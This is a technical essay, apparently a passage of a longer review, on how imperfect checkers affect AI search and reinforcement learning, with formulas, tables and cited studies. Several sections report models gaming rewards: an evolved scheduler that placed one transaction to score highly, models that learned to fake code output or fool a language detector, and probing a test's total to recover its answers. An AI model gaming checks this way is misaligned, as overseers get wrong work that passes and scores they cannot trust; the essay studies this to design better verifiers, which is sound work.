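A checker that never rejects a right candidate (t = 1) and accepts one wrong candidate in a thousand (f = 0.001) can be reliable on one problem and unreliable on a harder one. If 1% of candidates are right (p = 0.01), a million candidates include 10,000 right ones, which all pass, and 990 wrong ones that also pass, so 91% of the accepted candidates are right. On a harder problem with p = 0.0001, only 100 of the million are right and about 1,000 wrong ones pass, so the share falls to 9%. For nearly all accepted candidates to be right, f must be small compared with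 p.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. A passed check multiplies the odds that a candidate is right by t/f, so halving t lowers the odds as much as doubling f. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a language-model judge that accepted 83.8% of right answers and 33.6% of wrong ones on competition mathematics problems. Its approval multiplies the odds by only about 2.5. If half of all answers are right, 71% of the ones it accepts are right, but that share falls to 22% if only a tenth of all answers are right.

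f also depends on which model writes the programs. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) used the original tests of HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, as the checker and a much larger test suite to determine which programs were correct. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those by the stronger GPT-4o, probably because a stronger model's mistakes are subtler. The stronger model's accepted programs can still be more reliable. If the weak model were right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, the formula implies that 88% of the weak model's accepted programs would be correct, compared with 97% of the strong model's.

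### Showing that false acceptances are rare

One way to measure f is to give the checker many wrong candidates and count how many it accepts. If it has a false acceptance rate of f, the chance that it rejects n independent wrong candidates in a row is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ e^(−fn).

This chance falls to 5% when fn = ln 20, which is about 3. So after n rejections without an error, we can be 95% confident that f is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a checker with no false rejections.

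| Share of candidates that are right | Share of accepted candidates that are right if f = 0.001 | f needed to raise that share to 99% | Wrong candidates to reject without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99% | 1 in 890 | 2,700 |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 1 in 9,800 | 29,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 99,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 1 in 990,000 | 3,000,000 |

At one second per check, three million checks take 35 days. One false acceptance raises the required number of checks to about 4.7 million. Someone also has to know that every candidate in the sample is wrong, which requires a better checker or a way to make candidates that are wrong by construction.

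Even a perfect result applies only to candidates like those in the sample, and the candidates a search produces change as it runs. With f at one in a million, a search that tries three million independent wrong candidates has a 95% chance of finding at least one that passes. It then builds on that candidate. If half of the next thousand variants keep the exploit, the false acceptance rate among them is 50%, although the rate in a new random sample of the original kind of candidate would still be about one in a million.

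In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on sums of decimal numbers, using a checker that also accepted answers close to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, the false acceptance rate had risen to nearly 1.

### Resampling until a candidate passes

The simplest search generates candidates until one passes and submits that one. If every attempt has the same p, t and f, the submitted candidate is right with the probability given by the first formula, however many attempts came before it. The chance of submitting a right candidate within N attempts is

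(tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = tp + f(1 − p).

With p = 0.01, f = 0.001 and t = 1, this is 61% after 100 attempts and 91% after 1,000, and it never rises further. With a perfect checker it would be 63% after 100 attempts and over 99.99% after 1,000.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, pointed out this ceiling when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by making more attempts. They tested models on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple Python problems. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, even with unlimited attempts. The analysis assumes that the original tests never reject a correct program and that any program passing the larger suite is correct.

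Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once wrong submissions were penalized. When the penalty for a wrong submission was four times the reward for a right one, the best number was at most five for all four models they compared. Later attempts do worse because problems differ in difficulty. Each new attempt at a given problem is as likely to succeed as the last, but after a few attempts most easy problems have a right answer, and the search continues only on hard ones, where most accepted answers are wrong.

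The table shows the effect for a made-up set of problems. Half are easy (p = 0.5) and half are hard (p = 0.001). The checker has f = 0.01 and t = 1. A correct submission earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4, and not submitting scores 0.

| Maximum attempts | Average on easy problems | Average on hard problems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | −0.04 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.89 | −0.15 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.95 | −0.37 | 0.29 |
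| 100 | 0.95 | −2.37 | −0.71 |

Four attempts are best here. A hundred attempts do worse than submitting nothing.

False rejections matter most when there are few attempts. Iyengar describes an agent that fixed 32.5% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per issue. When a language model first had to approve each patch, the figure dropped to 25.1%, because the model rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second try.

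Combining checkers could raise the ceiling. If two checkers each accepted one wrong candidate in a thousand and their errors were independent, only one wrong candidate in a million would pass both. But checkers tend to make the same errors. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that a third of them passed at least six of eight language-model judges. Using the majority of nine judgments instead of one raised t from 93.1% to 95.5% but also raised f from 50.7% to 53.4%, so t/f fell slightly. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the same change multiplied t by 1.07 and f by 0.75, so t/f rose by more than 40%. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

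### When the highest score wins

Many searches keep the highest-scoring candidate instead of the first one to pass. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is then a poor guide to whether the winner is correct. If one of 8,000 accepted programs uses an exploit to outscore the rest, all of which are correct, then about 99.99% of the accepted programs are correct, but the search returns the wrong one. If each attempt has probability e of producing an exploit that outscores every correct program, a search of N independent attempts returns an exploit with probability 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ, which approaches 1 as N grows.

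*Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reports such a case. The task was to order 100 database transactions so that they finish as quickly as possible, and the score was 1,000,000 divided by one more than the finishing time. The checker tested whether any transaction appeared twice, but not whether all 100 appeared. One evolved program scheduled only one transaction. Its schedule finished at time 46 and scored 21,277, while the best schedule that included all 100 finished at time 227 and scored 4,386.

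Oved and colleagues ran this search 40 times with 200 steps each, and two of the 40 runs found the exploit. Studies in this field usually report one run, sometimes up to three. A single run would have had a 5% chance of finding the exploit, three runs about 15%, and ten runs 44%. More searching makes an exploit more likely to be the top result but also makes the checker's fault easier to notice.

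In a second study, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), the same researchers reran the programs and counted only schedules that placed every transaction. The winning program had placed 3 of 300 transactions across three workloads. The search had seemed to do 5.06 times as well as drawing programs independently from the same model, but after the correction it did 1.02 times as well. In the run most affected, the 69 highest-scoring programs and over a third of all candidates used the exploit.

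### An exploit that starts ahead of the solution

In reinforcement learning, an exploit competes with the real solution for a share of the model's future answers. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, gives a simple model of this competition:

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(rᵢ − r̄).

Here xᵢ is the share of answers of type i, rᵢ is their average reward, r̄ is the average reward of all answers, and t is time. Types with above-average reward become more common. For any two types, the logarithm of the ratio of their shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their average rewards. If both types always pass the check, the ratio never changes.

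Suppose a model uses an exploit in 0.2% of its first attempts at a hard problem, finds the real solution in 0.05%, and fails in the rest. The exploit is four times as common as the solution. If training eliminates the failures and leaves that ratio unchanged, every answer will pass the checker, but 80% will use the exploit and be wrong. The other 20% will be real solutions, which is 400 times the original rate.

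As in the sorting example, a penalty for drifting from the starting model leaves this ratio unchanged at the optimum. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that training with this penalty multiplies each starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(R/β), where R is the reward and β the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty preserves more of the failures. After rounding, the model ends with 79% exploits, 20% solutions and 2% failures when β = 0.1, and 22% exploits, 5% solutions and 73% failures when β = 0.2.

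Small differences in reward change the ratio of exploits to real solutions. If the checker rejects a tenth of the real solutions, for example because of their format, and always accepts the exploit, the replicator model predicts that the exploit will eventually take over completely. If the checker rejects a tenth of the exploits and accepts every real solution, the model predicts that the real solution will eventually take over, though the exploit will dominate for some time first. False rejections can therefore decide the outcome of training, whereas they only slow down a search that can make more attempts.

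This model assumes unlimited samples, constant rewards, and types of answer that do not influence one another. It also covers only one problem at a time, so it leaves out how an exploit spreads from one problem to another, which mattered in the LeetCode experiment.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) presents a more detailed model that is less favourable to the solution. It analyses GRPO, a widely used training method that compares each answer with others to the same problem. In this model, the most common of several equally rewarded answers eventually displaces the rest, so the exploit in this example would reach 100%. A type of answer that the model being trained produces more often receives more updates, so its share grows faster. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward itself creates this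 pressure towards a single outcome, and that the penalty only works against it.

### Random errors in the reward

Training can tolerate far more random checker errors than a person judging a single accepted candidate could. Right answers earn an average reward of t and wrong ones f, so in the replicator model right answers become more common whenever t is greater than f. The share of right answers, p, affects the speed of this change but not its direction.

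This is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers when p = 0.0001 and f = 0.001. Those rewards are spread over many different wrong answers. Each of them earns a reward once in a thousand attempts, while a right answer earns one every time. Training averages over many attempts, so the random errors average out.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small model to write Python with randomly altered test results. The model improved when t − f was positive and got worse when it was negative. In theory, a smaller positive difference only slows learning, but training budgets are limited, so slower learning can lower the final score. Gupta and Joshi report that with t − f = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 for error-free rewards.

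Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, looked for the error rate at which checker errors start to lower a model's score. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with the model's answers grouped by problem, and inverted every test result in a given share of the groups. The average score stayed within 1 percentage point of the clean result with up to 20% of groups inverted, and fell by about 2 points at 30% and by much more at 40%. The estimates are rough, with a 95% confidence interval at 20% that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

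Inverting a group reverses the update it would have caused. If 20% of groups are inverted, the average update keeps its direction but shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of its usual size. This calculation ignores the training method's limits on large updates.

At the same error rate, inverting the rewards of individual answers did more harm than inverting those of whole groups. With 10% errors, the best score was 0.864 for individual answers and 0.891 for whole groups, compared with 0.900 without errors. Hard problems may explain the difference. If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, inverting the whole group gives them equal rewards, so there is no update. Inverting only one reinforces a wrong answer.

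Tolerance for reward errors also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that when Lv and colleagues inverted the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed when 30% were inverted, although t − f was still 0.4. This literature may overstate how well training tolerates errors, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

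### Errors that a model can learn to produce

A model can learn to trigger a checker's errors if they depend on the answer's content, but not if they are random, because then no change in its answers makes an error more likely. Egashira and colleagues compared the two kinds of error using the decimal sums described above. Without errors, training raised the share of right answers from about 20% to about 90%. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% mostly delayed the improvement.

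Gupta and Joshi then made the checker accept any answer that contained a certain word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct reasoning, and its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the word was "python", the model wrote something that looked like program code, made up the program's output, and ended with 0.6% of its answers right. The outcome depended on how common the rewarded behaviour was at the start and whether it tended to occur with right or wrong answers.

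The starting value of f did not reliably predict how much training suffered. When the checker accepted answers within a set distance of the right one, accuracy levelled off below the clean result. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range, so that the checker accepted wrong answers on only one side of the right one. This lowered f at the start but made training worse, apparently because the model could now earn more reward by shifting its guesses to that side.

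Models could learn to avoid false rejections. Two models were trained with a checker that rejected every answer in English, which at first meant nearly 100% of correct answers. One model switched to Chinese, and the other added repeated English words that made the language detector misidentify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic.

Using an exact checker for one step in ten largely restored training in the cases where accuracy had levelled off. In the "python" case, preventing the collapse required an exact check every second step. Even then, the model usually kept the behaviour that the faulty checker rewarded and combined it with correct reasoning, so its wrong answers would still pass that checker.

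Errors that always favour the same wrong program do not necessarily spread to new tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 400 steps on 250 MBPP tasks. One version was trained with the original tests, about three per task, and the other with about a hundred per task. The original, weaker tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on new tasks the two versions differed by only 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75.

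Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that had passed the weak tests and failed the larger suite. Of these, 47.6% were certainly wrong, and the rest included programs that had failed because of faults in the larger suite. The share of false acceptances was at its long-run level from the start. Untrained models made the same mistakes, so training seems to have selected existing errors rather than taught new ones. As with EleutherAI's exploits, a wrong program for one task is of little use on another. The result covers only small models and short training runs, and a larger model might find something that the weak tests have in common.

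### Cheap checks followed by costly ones

Running a second, more accurate check on only the accepted candidates lowers f and takes less compute than running it on everything. With p = 0.0001, f = 0.001 and t = 1, a fast first check passes about 1,100 of a million candidates, 100 of them right. The slower second check then runs about 1,100 times instead of a million. If it accepts all the right candidates and one in a thousand of the wrong ones, about one wrong candidate remains, and 99% of the final candidates are right.

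The second check's rate has to hold for wrong candidates that have already passed the first. If both checks miss the same errors, the second accepts most of the wrong candidates that passed the first, and adding it achieves little. By the rule of three, confirming the rate takes about 3,000 such candidates. Finding them still means running the first check on about three million wrong candidates, but the slower second check runs only 3,000 times.

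A second check on rejected candidates is meant to raise t instead. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) applies this check to mathematics answers that simple rules have rejected. A small language model reviews some of the rejections to estimate how many are mistaken, and training corrects for that rate. Gupta and Joshi report an improvement of 1.2 to 2.8 points with real checkers.

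Janus, the system by Liu and colleagues that builds on a candidate only after a full evaluation, ranks candidates in the low-compute stage. A language model uses background knowledge of the task to write several scoring programs. Janus adjusts these programs as full evaluations come in and gives more weight to those whose recommended candidates did well. It also sends some unranked candidates straight to full evaluation, in case all the programs score the same kind of design too low.

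Liu and colleagues compared Janus with a baseline search that had no low-compute scores. They counted how many full evaluations each needed to reach 99% of the baseline's final improvement.

| Task | Without cheap scores | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast charging of a battery | 82 | 32 |
| Managing queues in a computer network | 222 | 100 |
| Separating wavelengths of light | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
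| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, based on three runs per method and task. The full evaluations were simulations, so a design that exploited an error in the simulator would pass both stages, and only a physical test could reveal the error.

### How reuse wears out a held-out test

A held-out test loses its value when it is used to choose which programs to keep, even if no program exploits it. Suppose each program in a set can solve half of all problems of a certain kind. On a test of 100 such problems, their scores would average 50, with a standard deviation of 5 points due to chance. If the programs' chance errors are independent, the best of 10 would score about 58 on average, the best of 100 about 63, and the best of 1,000 about 66. On a new test, each winner would score about 50. To keep this bias to 1 percentage point when choosing among 100 programs,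 the test would need about 15,700 problems.

Versions of one program tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the bias, but the bias can still matter when the differences of interest are small. In the experiments by Plesner and colleagues, the model trained without errors scored 0.884 at the last common checkpoint (a saved version of the model), while the best checkpoint of each run averaged 0.900. This 1.6-point difference is larger than the loss they measured with 20% of groups inverted, though part of it may be real, since a model can get worse late in training. They therefore based their main comparison on two fixed checkpoints, but they warn that all the scores come from the same 90 problems and that they had no held-out test set.

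A search that adapts to each result can make a test useless much faster. Suppose the test consists of 100 yes-or-no questions and reports only the total score. A program can answer "yes" to everything, then change one answer at a time and check whether the total goes up or down. After 101 submissions, it has found every answer and can score 100% without being able to solve any of the questions.

Using a held-out test only to reject exploits slows this down but does not prevent it. If the test misses one exploit in ten and the search tries again after each rejection, the chance that at least one of 20 different exploits gets through is 88%. Used this way, the test becomes a second stage of the checker, with its own false acceptance rate.
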